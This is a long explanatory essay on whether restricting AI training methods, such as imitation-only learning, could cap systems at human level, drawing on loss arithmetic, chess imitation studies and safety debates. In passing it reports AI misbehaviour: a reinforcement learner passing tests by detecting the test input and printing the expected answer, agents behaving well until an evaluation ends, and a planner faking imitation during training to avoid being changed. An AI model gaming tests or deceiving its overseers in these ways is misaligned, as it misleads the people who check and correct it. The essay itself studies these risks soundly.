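# Can Restrictions on Training Methods Serve as a Verifiable Human-Level Cap on AI?

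## What would it mean to cap AI at human level by restricting how it is trained?

A human-level cap is a limit meant to keep an AI system's abilities from going far beyond those of capable people. Most proposals for such a cap limit what a system can do or how much computing power a developer uses for it. A smaller group instead sets training-method rules, which restrict how developers may train a model. Under these rules, developers may build large and useful models as long as the models learn only in certain ways, such as by copying people.

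Pausing AI somewhere near human ability is a current policy proposal. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox write that the plan would pause in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning systems like people, but cheaper, faster, and with a population that doubles once or twice a year. This is an unusual sense of "human level", and in the same scenario GDP grows by about 85% by 2032–33. A cap in this sense limits how good one system can be at a task, but not how fast it runs or how many copies there are.

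### The stages of training

Developers usually train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, in three stages. The task of fixing a small bug shows how they differ. A shop's program should add up the takings for every day of the month, but the total is always too low because the loop stops a day early. The programmer wrote `range(1, n)`, which in Python counts from 1 to n − 1, instead of `range(1, n + 1)`.

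In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. It does this to reduce the average loss, where the loss at each point is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct piece. Suppose the text contains an old bug report with the corrected line of code, and the model assigns the missing "+ 1" a probability of 0.2. The loss at that point is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. The model's pretraining loss is its average loss on text it has not seen before.

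This stage produces a base model. Given the shop's program, the model continues the document, perhaps with a fix or with a second forum user complaining about the same bug, since both appear in the text it learned from.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Skilled programmers write requests and good answers to them, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. When asked to repair the shop's program, the model now replies with a repair.

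Both stages are imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour, usually human, by raising the probability it gives to that behaviour. The explainer *What is imitation learning?* says that an imitator learns from watching another agent act, whereas a reinforcement learner learns from the results of its own actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) formally treats the imitator and the demonstrator as policies, which are rules for picking an action given everything that has happened so far. With a good imitator in charge, events should unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. This is hard to achieve because one mistake can create a situation the demonstrator never faced. For example, if the model's first edit garbles the shop's program, it then has to repair a file unlike any in its examples.

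In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose it writes sixteen repairs, a script runs the shop's tests on each, and four pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. A common version of the method raises or lowers each attempt's probability in proportion to its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for the four that passed and −0.25 for the other twelve. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. Any repair that passes becomes more likely, whether it adds the missing "+ 1", is a better rewrite than any programmer in the corpus would have thought of, or checks for the test's input and prints the expected total.

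Outcome-based reinforcement learning lets a model try tasks and strengthens whatever led to a good final result. Process-based feedback instead rewards steps a person approves of, whether or not the final result is good. For example, when a model is fixing a bug, a programmer might read its proposed next step, such as "print the loop's last value", and score how sensible it looks before anyone runs it. Engineers would still call this reinforcement learning, since the model learns from scores on its own attempts. But a brilliant step gets no reward if the programmer can't see the point of it, so some people expect process-based feedback to keep a model closer to human judgement.

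Developers combine these methods. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a purely predictive base model. A rule that permits one method and forbids another would therefore have to separate methods that developers now use together.

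### Rules on performance and rules on method

In the shop's case, a performance rule might forbid any model that can fix more than a certain share of the bugs that would take a skilled programmer a day, while a method rule might forbid training on whether the tests passed. Rules on inputs, such as the ceiling on training computation in one proposed treaty against superintelligence, resemble method rules because they also apply to how the model is made. A limit on pretraining loss is harder to classify because it governs a stage of training by measuring a result.

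*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), written by a lawyer, argues that a ban has to take hold before any harm occurs, and so needs thresholds as crisp as those in nuclear treaties. It proposes thresholds on capabilities, such as the ability to replicate without help, and predicts that companies' lawyers would find ways around a ceiling on computing power alone. But the nuclear comparison also partly supports limits on inputs. One of the thresholds the paper cites is eight kilograms of plutonium, which inspectors can weigh without estimating what a bomb made from it would do.

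Much of the appeal of a method rule is that it applies before the model exists and does not depend on tests that may miss what the model can do. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from an AI company, notes that people found many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release. Drawing out the abilities a model already has, known as elicitation, takes prompts, tools and patience, and a low score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right method. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, raised a worse problem in an interview with the Center for AI Policy recorded in September 2024. An agent advanced enough to recognise a test has every reason to behave well until the test is over, and years of good results with weaker agents would give no warning of this.

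### Three families of rule

The strictest family of restrictions, imitation only, allows developers to train a model only on recorded human behaviour. The model may learn from a million recorded repairs, but developers may not train it on its own attempts at the shop's program, whether they pass or fail.

A looser rule would forbid only outcome-based reinforcement learning. It would ban the script that scores the sixteen repairs but still allow the programmer to mark each step.

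Corpus restrictions limit the data a model learns from without changing the learning method. A developer might have to exclude source code, for example, or technical writing above a certain level, on the theory that a model that has never seen a program will be bad at fixing one. Such a rule can be combined with either of the other two kinds of restriction. No one seems to have advocated it as a way to cap ability as explicitly as people have advocated the other two.

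### What the proposers asked for

The nearest thing to an imitation-only proposal is Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), a short forum post that put a question to other researchers. Cohen's recipe was concrete. Put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio, and record what they type in response. Find the single policy that best explains the typing, given the recordings and some prior expectations, and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing further. (The recipe is a restricted corpus as well, and a far narrower one than the mass of text that goes into pretraining.)

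Cohen's post was optimistic about such imitations because they could run much faster than a person thinks and because people could make very many of them. Cohen wanted to know whether a large number of them could police the world well enough to stop anyone from building a hostile superhuman AI. The imitations were supposed to be safe because they copied humans faithfully, and the human-level limit on each one's abilities was only a by-product of that copying. Cohen has since defended the safety claim at length with Marcus Hutter in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025).

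A commenter on the 2019 post objected that an imitation accurate enough to be safe has to reproduce a great deal about people that is irrelevant to most jobs, while a reinforcement learner needs to model people only as closely as its task demands. The dangerous system might then cost less to build, and arrive sooner, than the safe one. Cohen agreed about tasks such as chess that involve no modelling of people, but thought that a system able to take over the world would have to model human strategic reasoning anyway. If the commenter is right, developers will not settle on imitation by themselves, and somebody would have to enforce it. The post had already described convincing every serious lab to stick to imitating humans as a challenge, "neither trivial nor hopeless".

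Conjecture's stated aim was to bound a system's capabilities to "a human-like regime", so that nobody crosses into dangerous territory without noticing, and it wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". But it proposed to restrict a system's design rather than its training. Developers would build a system from parts they understand, keep track of every part they don't, and use as few of the latter as they can. Conjecture's test was whether these systems could replace the humans in any working arrangement without much changing how the arrangement behaves. A giant network trained only on human text would obey an imitation-only rule but fail this standard, because nobody understands its inner workings. Conjecture's later description takes the same approach, with purpose-trained components and sparing use of language models. The 2023 post held back most technical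 detail, so it gives an inspector little to apply as a rule. It also acknowledged that a malicious or careless user could defeat the approach entirely.

"Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in *Science* in 2024 by Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, is the proposal closest to legislation. It targets long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the law would define such agents, choose proxies for their capability, and forbid anyone to develop them above a certain level. The proxies would come from a list of dangerous capabilities and from estimates of the resources and training regime needed to reach them. Cohen offered training computation as one measure, acknowledged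 that it was rough, and put the safe level somewhere between 10 to the "20 something" and 10 to the "30 something" operations.

The ban is meant to protect against misaligned goals. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would benefit from removing anything that might interrupt its reward, including people, and that no valid test can show in advance that a given agent wouldn't do this. The ban would loosen as the science improved. Cohen would also exempt systems that are "basically like pure human imitations", however capable they are at imitating, believing they won't use those capabilities for radically superhuman activities. The definition of a long-term planning agent doesn't exactly match a ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning. Cohen called long-horizon reinforcement learners the central example of such an agent, but a model rewarded for passing the shop's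 tests within five minutes arguably has no long horizon.

A developer can avoid reinforcement learning and still aim for superintelligence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, described an approach to safe superintelligence based on a predictor "not trained by reinforcement learning". He expects that choice of method to make the system honest, but clearly does not expect it to limit the system to human ability.

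### Two tests

Most of these proposals had another purpose, so the arguments for them don't establish that they would work as caps. Whether a rule would work as a cap depends on two tests.

One question is whether obeying the rule implies the cap. Suppose a well-funded developer follows the rule to the letter but otherwise pushes as hard as possible, with more text, larger models and better demonstrators. If that can produce a model that far surpasses capable people, the rule is not a human-level cap, though it may be worth having for other reasons. The answer isn't obvious. Cohen expects a good imitator's output to be about as competent as the person it imitates, but told the Center for AI Policy that predicting people very well might take cognitive capacity well beyond theirs, and that retraining toward another objective might unlock that capacity.

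The other test of a training restriction is whether anyone outside the developer can check that it was obeyed. The corrected line in the shop's program reads `range(1, n + 1)` whether the model learned it from recorded repairs or from thousands of scored attempts, so the repair alone doesn't reveal which method was used. An outside inspector needs evidence from the finished model, records of the training run, or the chips that ran it. The more exactly a rule defines imitation, the more of that evidence the inspector will have to see.

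## Does learning to predict human text stop at human ability?

The simplest argument for an imitation-only cap is that people wrote the training text, so a model can learn to reproduce it without abilities that people lack. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a forum post that ultimately rejects this argument, illustrates it with the genome of the next pandemic virus. Nobody knows that genome, so it appears nowhere on the internet, and a model can predict the internet perfectly well without it.

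Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict what comes next. For a number this small, it could try one prime after another. But if the primes have 309 digits each, a size common in internet encryption, the writer's laptop can still multiply them in an instant, while no published method would let an existing computer factor the product in a human lifetime.

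The line is hard to predict because the product comes before its factors. If the factors came first, the model would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that texts often describe an outcome before the events that produced it.

Ordinary text can also be hard to predict. A scientist writes up the results of an experiment after running it, but the model has to predict them without running anything. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter, gives the hypothetical example of doctors writing case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. One doctor notes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later spiked a fever. To predict the fever from the first half of the note, and to keep getting such predictions right, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease.

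### What the loss measures

With base-2 logarithms a model's loss comes out in bits, and every halving of the probability it gave to the correct continuation costs one more bit. If *p* stands for the probabilities with which people continue a text, and *q* for the probabilities that the model assigns, the average loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

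D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

H(p) is the entropy of human text, meaning the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows exactly how likely each continuation is. D(p ‖ q) is the divergence between the human distribution and the model's, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Training can't change the entropy, so it can only shrink the divergence.

In an invented example, 70% of people who write "17 × 24 =" in a homework forum continue with the correct answer, 408, and 30% mistakenly write 398. Three models might handle this as follows.

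| Model's probability for 408 | Model's probability for 398 | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 2.00 |

The model that nearly always gets the arithmetic right has the worst loss, because it assigns almost no probability to a mistake people often make.

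The result is very different for the list of primes. The writer chose the two primes at random, which adds about 2,000 bits of entropy, a loss no reader could avoid when the product appears. Once the product is on the page, it determines the factors, so the remaining entropy is close to zero. A model that can't factor has to spread its guesses over roughly 2¹⁰¹³ primes of the right size, so its loss on the first factor is about 1,000 bits. Its loss on the second is close to zero because it can divide the product by the first. The 1,000 bits are all divergence, because entropy doesn't depend on how hard something is to compute.

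The formula helps separate three claims that people tend to confuse: that the objective has no ceiling at human level, that training will actually make a model more capable than people, and that the model's ordinary outputs will show that greater capability.

The objective has no ceiling at human ability. The divergence reaches zero only when the model predicts as well as anything could from the same context, and no term in the formula depends on how well a person would predict. Even readers who disliked Yudkowsky's essay mostly accept this. In the later discussion attached to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reviewer faulted much of the essay's reasoning but accepted that being human isn't enough to solve the training task. The reviewer also called the abilities of a purely predictive model an "academic" question by 2024, since developers were adding so many other kinds of training,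 but an imitation-only rule would make it a practical question again.

### People are poor predictors of text

Language models were already better than people at predicting text by 2022. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which 60 people read web text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and guessed each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice barely helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

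The players may have done worse because the software splits some words into tokens at odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues looked only at tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, but they couldn't tell how much of the narrowing came from excluding split words and how much from some other bias that the filter introduced.

They also tried to estimate human perplexity, which is closer to what training minimises. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidates at a time, the real next token and one proposed by the smallest version of GPT-2, and gave odds between them. The participants' estimated perplexity was worse than that model's. The estimate is rough, because people who are bad at stating odds get worse scores, and some participants found the scoring confusing.

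*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have outpredicted people partly by storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning. In 2022 these models still wrote worse than people did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all of them, including details that no reader would care about. A model could therefore beat people at prediction without being very capable. A rule against pretraining loss below the human level would have outlawed even the smallest GPT-2, from 2019.

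### How strong the incentive is

Failing to factor adds about 1,000 bits to the loss on each entry. If such an entry appears once in every billion tokens, that averages out to a millionth of a bit per token. The total loss is a few bits per token, about 3.6 for one of the mid-sized models that Shlegeris and colleagues tested, so learning to factor would reduce it by less than one part in three million. A model with half of a factoring algorithm also predicts these entries about as badly as a model with none, so training provides hardly any signal for partial progress.

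Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky. His example was a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program can win a third of its games just by guessing. Christiano agreed that prediction could produce wildly superhuman systems in the limit, but he didn't think the difficulty of a perfect score was much evidence about models that are nowhere near it.

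Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that predicting internet text doesn't cap out at human intelligence but disputed what Yudkowsky concluded from it. Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and said it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking like humans. Kulveit answered that brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will receive next, and that without resource limits this task is about as general and as hard as predicting text. For example, a physicist analysing collisions at a particle accelerator needs a predictive model of an enormous number of high-energy events. In Kulveit's view, people and models differ in what data they receive and in how their resources limit them, and those differences could lead a model to think either like a human or in very alien ways.

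Kulveit also objected to inferring what a system will do from what would minimize its loss. Some people try to predict lottery numbers and would gain by succeeding, but this reveals very little about human abilities. A model with limited capacity will use it where it reduces loss the most. It may learn to reproduce someone's systematic mistakes, often by copying the process that leads to them, but not the random ones.

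All this weakens the factoring example as a forecast much more than it weakens the example of the doctors. Suppose that one token in a thousand comes from medical case notes, and that a better understanding of disease reduces the prediction loss on each of those tokens by a tenth of a bit. The average reduction across all tokens is then a ten-thousandth of a bit, a hundred times the reduction from factoring. A model can also achieve it gradually, since every small improvement in its understanding of disease helps a little. If training on human text does take a model beyond human ability, it will probably be through regularities like these, which are common in the text and easy to learn piece by piece.

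There is also a limit to how much a model can learn from observation alone. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that many different causes can fit the same text equally well, especially when the text is noisy and has many authors. Scientists run experiments to rule out some of the possible explanations, but a model learning from a fixed corpus can't run an experiment or order a blood test. Even a perfect reasoner might be left with many theories about the bat farmer's disease.

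### What a perfect imitator writes

Plain sampling draws each token at random with exactly the probabilities that the model assigns. If training reduced the divergence to zero, a model sampled this way would write just what people write, and just as often. Asked for 17 × 24, it would answer 398 three times in ten, even if some part of the network had computed the correct answer, 408. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their errors and act them out without being equally error-prone herself.

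*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argues against expecting superintelligence from pretraining, because base models are trained to predict what people would write. Even if a base model somehow contained the solution to alignment, giving it in response to the prompt "The solution to alignment is:" would be a prediction error, since nobody who writes those words today has the solution. Presenting the prompt as an excerpt from a 2050 textbook doesn't help much, because text that opens that way on today's internet mostly comes from discussions of how to prompt language models. The post even suggests that better training could make superhuman answers rarer. A half-trained model might overgeneralise past human ability, much as children say "goed" until they learn the exceptions, and then lose that ability as it fits the data more closely.

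Cohen and colleagues proved a related result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability stays below a calculable bound when the imitator acts instead. The imitator starts untrained and requests the demonstrator's help less and less often as it learns. If a superhuman feat counts as an event that the demonstrator would almost never bring about, the theorem limits how often the imitator could perform one.

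But these guarantees depend on where the prompt comes from, as the list of primes shows. A perfect imitator starting from a blank page will print a 617-digit number followed by its two factors. Anyone with a laptop could have produced that line by choosing the factors first, so it doesn't look superhuman. If the same model is instead given a 617-digit number from somebody else's encryption key, laid out in the style of the page, it will print the correct factors and break the key, because the people who wrote such numbers in the corpus followed them with the correct factors. The sampling is as plain as before, but the prompt no longer comes from a writer who already knew the answer.

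The same goes for the doctors' notes. People write some notes after seeing how the patient fared, so predicting what comes next in a new patient's history can require a forecast that no doctor may be able to give. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests thinking of the internet as written by the entire universe, with people as the part that touches the keyboard. It gives the example of published games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A model could lower its loss on those games by learning to play at Stockfish's level. A strict imitation-only rule could exclude Stockfish's moves, since no human chose them, but laboratory results and case histories would be hard to exclude because people wrote them.

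In a reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter called titotal proposed training a future GPT on every human chess game and no computer games. titotal argued that the model might learn to predict the world champion's moves very well, but Stockfish would still beat it easily because it would have learned human chess. Shlomi answered that if the game records name the winner before listing the moves, a user could start a record with a win for White and get superhuman play from a good enough predictor. Chess models sometimes outplay the people whose games they learned from, but they are still far below Stockfish's level.

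### Drawing out what the model holds

Whether the cap holds therefore depends heavily on how developers get answers from the model. Always taking the likeliest answer, instead of sampling, makes the homework model output 408 every time. Selecting among many samples can improve results further. If people would write a certain brilliant proof once in a million attempts, a perfect imitator would too, and a developer with a reliable proof checker could generate a few million attempts and keep one that works. Picking one output in a million supplies about 20 bits of information. Finding a 309-digit factor by blind guessing would take about 1,000 bits, far more than any feasible amount of sampling could supply, so selection helps mainly with tasks that people occasionally manage.

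A model also pools what many people know. A large model has read more of Wikipedia, and code in more programming languages, than any person. One commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* noted that human experts specialise, so a system that matches each expert in their own field is far more capable than any one person, even if it never combines two fields. On a strict reading of "human level", breadth alone might exceed the cap. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) adds tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but can't state. A model that predicts those judgements accurately has that knowledge somewhere in its parameters, and engineers might be able to use it in ways that people can't. The essay found little evidence of superhuman performance at the time.

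It is less clear how easily the pool can be used. *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* lists several possibilities. A model might first estimate what kind of person wrote the prompt, then use only the knowledge and skills such a person would have. Light further training wouldn't easily make that model superhuman. Or the model might be a single reasoner with superhuman knowledge of the world, which predicts what a given person would say and leaves out the rest. The two models' outputs might look the same, but it would take much less work to bring out the second model's hidden ability.

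In August 2025, *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* granted that language models probably contain many unextracted discoveries, but argued that a prompt might need so much information to elicit one that whoever wrote it could almost derive the answer unaided. It also called the models surprisingly poor at combining ideas from their training data. Since then an OpenAI model has settled Erdős's unit distance problem, a geometry question open since 1946, and *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes the solution as carrying over an idea from a different subfield. This makes it hard to believe that the knowledge pooled in these models will stay inaccessible once somebody works at extracting it. It doesn't prove that a pure imitator would have made the connection, because leading developers now train such models with much more than imitation.

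Christiano proposed a test of how much of a model's ability goes beyond copying humans. The model predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's useful thinking comes from reproducing human reasoning, whereas if the first does, the model has knowledge of its own. In 2023 Christiano thought each method was smarter in some ways, and expected imitating human steps to be more useful for most economically important tasks. That is the more hopeful case for a cap, because it is harder for a model that thinks by copying human steps to go beyond human methods. However, Christiano expected imitation to lose this advantage as prediction approached its limit.

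To hold, a cap must keep the model from performing much above human level under any practical combination of prompting, selection and permitted training, not just on typical prompts. Further training is the hardest of these to control, and keeping the trained model close to the original imitator may not be enough. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues found that a penalty for straying from a purely predictive model does not reliably control a reinforcement learner.

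### Safety is a different conclusion

Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, ask whether a very advanced imitator would wipe out humanity. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should not take control and let everyone die, which would make it easy to tell from a person. The argument relies on data that comes from people and on a learner good enough to detect when its behaviour stops looking human, and it applies only while the system continues to imitate.

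Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a planner forming inside the imitator and pursuing its own ends. Yudkowsky had argued that if a system can simulate a human working out how to reach a goal, then something inside the system must be able to work that out. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planning subroutine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Given the goal of manufacturing computers, it might return a list of emails to send and payments to make, but it would not send the emails or make the payments. Some other part of the model would have to carry out the plan, and the need to imitate human reasoning gives no reason for that part to exist.

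David Krueger's 2019 forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a model that imitates human decisions well has probably learned a planning process close to the one behind them, but not identical to it. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, and the model may learn the same process without the limit. Gaining power over people could be useful to such a planner. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, since small errors of imitation might be harmless and developers might use only models that can't plan in this way.

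Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset, and nobody in the dataset plans without limits, so a predictor that models people as unlimited planners predicts worse and training should correct it. This is persuasive where limited and unlimited planners would act differently in the recorded data, but less so for situations unlike anything in the data, because the two kinds of planner might have agreed on every recorded decision.

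A planner might also imitate well during training only to avoid being changed, then pursue its own aims once deployed. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training, such a planner would do nothing helpful except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. Since this approval doesn't improve the predictions, training should replace the planner with something that does. They say the argument is not conclusive and gets more complicated in networks that use the same parameters for several purposes.

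These replies leave it unclear why the imitator would be safe. One commenter on an online summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed with the conclusion but objected that no human has ever controlled humanity because no human was able to. History therefore gives no evidence of what people would do with that much power, and the commenter suspected that some would use it to rule everyone else. The commenter thought imitators are probably safe because they won't become godlike, not because they have human motives. Another participant thought motives did matter, since most people who came into ten million dollars would invest it and enjoy their lives instead of gambling it on a bid for world domination.

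Cohen and Hutter rely on human limits in one place, where they consider someone asking an imitator to continue a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. They argue that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful imitation of the author won't contain a plan that works. Elsewhere they rely on the imitator's competence, since it has to be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning.

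So the cap could fail even if Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is right. A model that forecasts epidemics better than any doctor, and otherwise behaves like a decent person, would fit everything they argue and still be far beyond human ability in medicine. A model that stays within human ability can also be dangerous. For example, a faithful copy of a skilled poisoner would be dangerous to anyone it worked against.

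## How far above or below their human teachers do imitation-trained models end up?

Chess makes it unusually easy to compare an imitator with its teachers, because ratings put both on the same scale. Players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. Most of the research uses games from Lichess, a free chess website. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports an average rating of 1525 there, with a tenth of players above 2000.

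In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to predict how written records of Lichess games continue. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The training data contained only moves and results, without ratings, rules or images of the board. Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, while the model capped at 1500 did not exceed 1500.

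The gains depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours likely moves when it samples. At temperature 1, the program samples moves using the model's own probabilities. At a lower temperature, it first raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the program plays them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.001, the setting behind the ratings of about 1500, it almost always plays the most likely move.

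For the model trained on the weakest players, this setting raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%, but it added only about two percentage points to the estimated chance of winning from an average position. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where ordinary sampling risked a serious blunder.

### How a crowd of weak players beats each of its members

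Zhang and colleagues also proved when this can happen. Think of a player as a list of probabilities, one for each legal move in a given position. If the training games come equally from k players, a perfect imitator learns the average of their lists:

f̄(move | position) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(move | position)

If every move has a score for how good it is, a player's expected score is the sum of the moves' scores, each multiplied by its probability. Averaging the players' probabilities therefore also averages their expected scores. At temperature 1, the imitator's expected score is exactly the mean of its teachers' expected scores, so it can't exceed the best teacher's.

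Lowering the temperature can avoid this limit because the model then more often picks the move that the players as a group make most often. By the theorem, if always picking that move scores higher overall than the best player, then sampling at any sufficiently low temperature does too.

Combining the move choices of several specialists can produce a stronger player than any of them. Suppose one player is perfect in openings, another in middlegames and a third in endgames, and each picks at random outside their own phase. Every position has ten legal moves, of which one is good. If the three phases are equally common, each player finds the good move 40% of the time. In any position, averaging the three players' move probabilities gives the good move a 40% chance and each bad move less than 7%. A program that samples from this average does no better than any one player, but a program that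 always takes the most likely move plays perfectly.

This works only because the bad moves differ from one another. Suppose 101 judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. If they err independently, about 61 of them are right on a typical question, give or take five, and the number rarely drops below the 51 needed for a majority. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time. It is right much less often if the judges tend to be wrong about the same questions, even if each judge is still right 60% of the time.

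| How the judges err | One judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 60% chance of being right on every question | 60% | 98% |
| A common misconception affects a fifth of the questions: 20% right on those, 70% on the rest | 60% | 80% |
| A common misconception affects half of the questions: 30% right on those, 90% on the rest | 60% | 50% |

In the last case the vote is worse than a single judge, because it turns a probable mistake into a nearly certain one.

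### Why strong players are harder to surpass

Zhang and colleagues think the model with the 1500 limit failed because its teachers were too alike. A player rated 1000 plays rather like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, which a vote removes, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. To check this, the researchers measured how varied players' choices were in positions that had come up many times, and found that the variety fell as the rating limit rose. The check covers mainly openings and endgames, since most middlegame positions occur only once. It may also be that small networks that aren't given the board position have trouble getting past 1500 whoever their teachers are.

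Another family of chess imitators shows the same pattern, though, and its networks do see the board. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their co-authors built nine versions of Maia, a program that predicts what move a person would play. Each version learned from games in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 up to 1900, and picks its move without looking ahead. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts the human move up to 53% of the time. They also said that every version plays above its own band because, like a committee, it averages out the mistakes of individual players.

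The version of Maia trained on the weakest players, those rated in the 1100s, fits this description well. Lichess rated it 1582 in long games and 1459 in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Those ratings are roughly 430 and 300 points above the middle of its training band.

The highest version of Maia, trained on players rated in the 1900s, does not fit this pattern. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that each increase in the teachers' ratings raised Maia's rating by much less. The highest version was clearly weaker than its teachers in most games, by an estimated hundreds of points. The exception was bullet chess, where people have about a minute for the whole game and rely on intuition. In Go, programs that imitated top experts and masters had not got past the middle of the expert range.

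Voting removes careless mistakes, which are a large part of what holds weak players back. Strong players rely more on calculating ahead, and a network that picks a move immediately may predict many of their choices without being able to do the calculation. So the same training method produced one program much stronger than its teachers and another much weaker, depending on what the teachers were good at.

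### What many teachers know together

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish voting from two other ways to combine what people know, which they call skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three on a fictional encyclopedia, a network of facts about invented people and places. Simulated experts each knew part of it and wrote paragraphs based on what they believed. A language model then learned from those paragraphs.

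In the voting experiment, experts knew as little as a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained to imitate 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

The vote would fail if people shared the same misconceptions, but skill selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, for an average of 60%. If nine in ten texts on each subject come from its specialist, an imitator that gives each answer as often as it appears in those texts is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time in both fields. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it rests on the assumption that every player is equally likely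 to supply each example. In the experiment, models trained on experts who each knew 1% of the encyclopedia came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

Skill generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert may know who taught a certain composer and another may know where that teacher was born, but neither alone can say where the composer's teacher was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for simple guessing from patterns in the data. When it first wrote down the intermediate step, which splits the question into two that individual experts could answer, it got more than 60% right.

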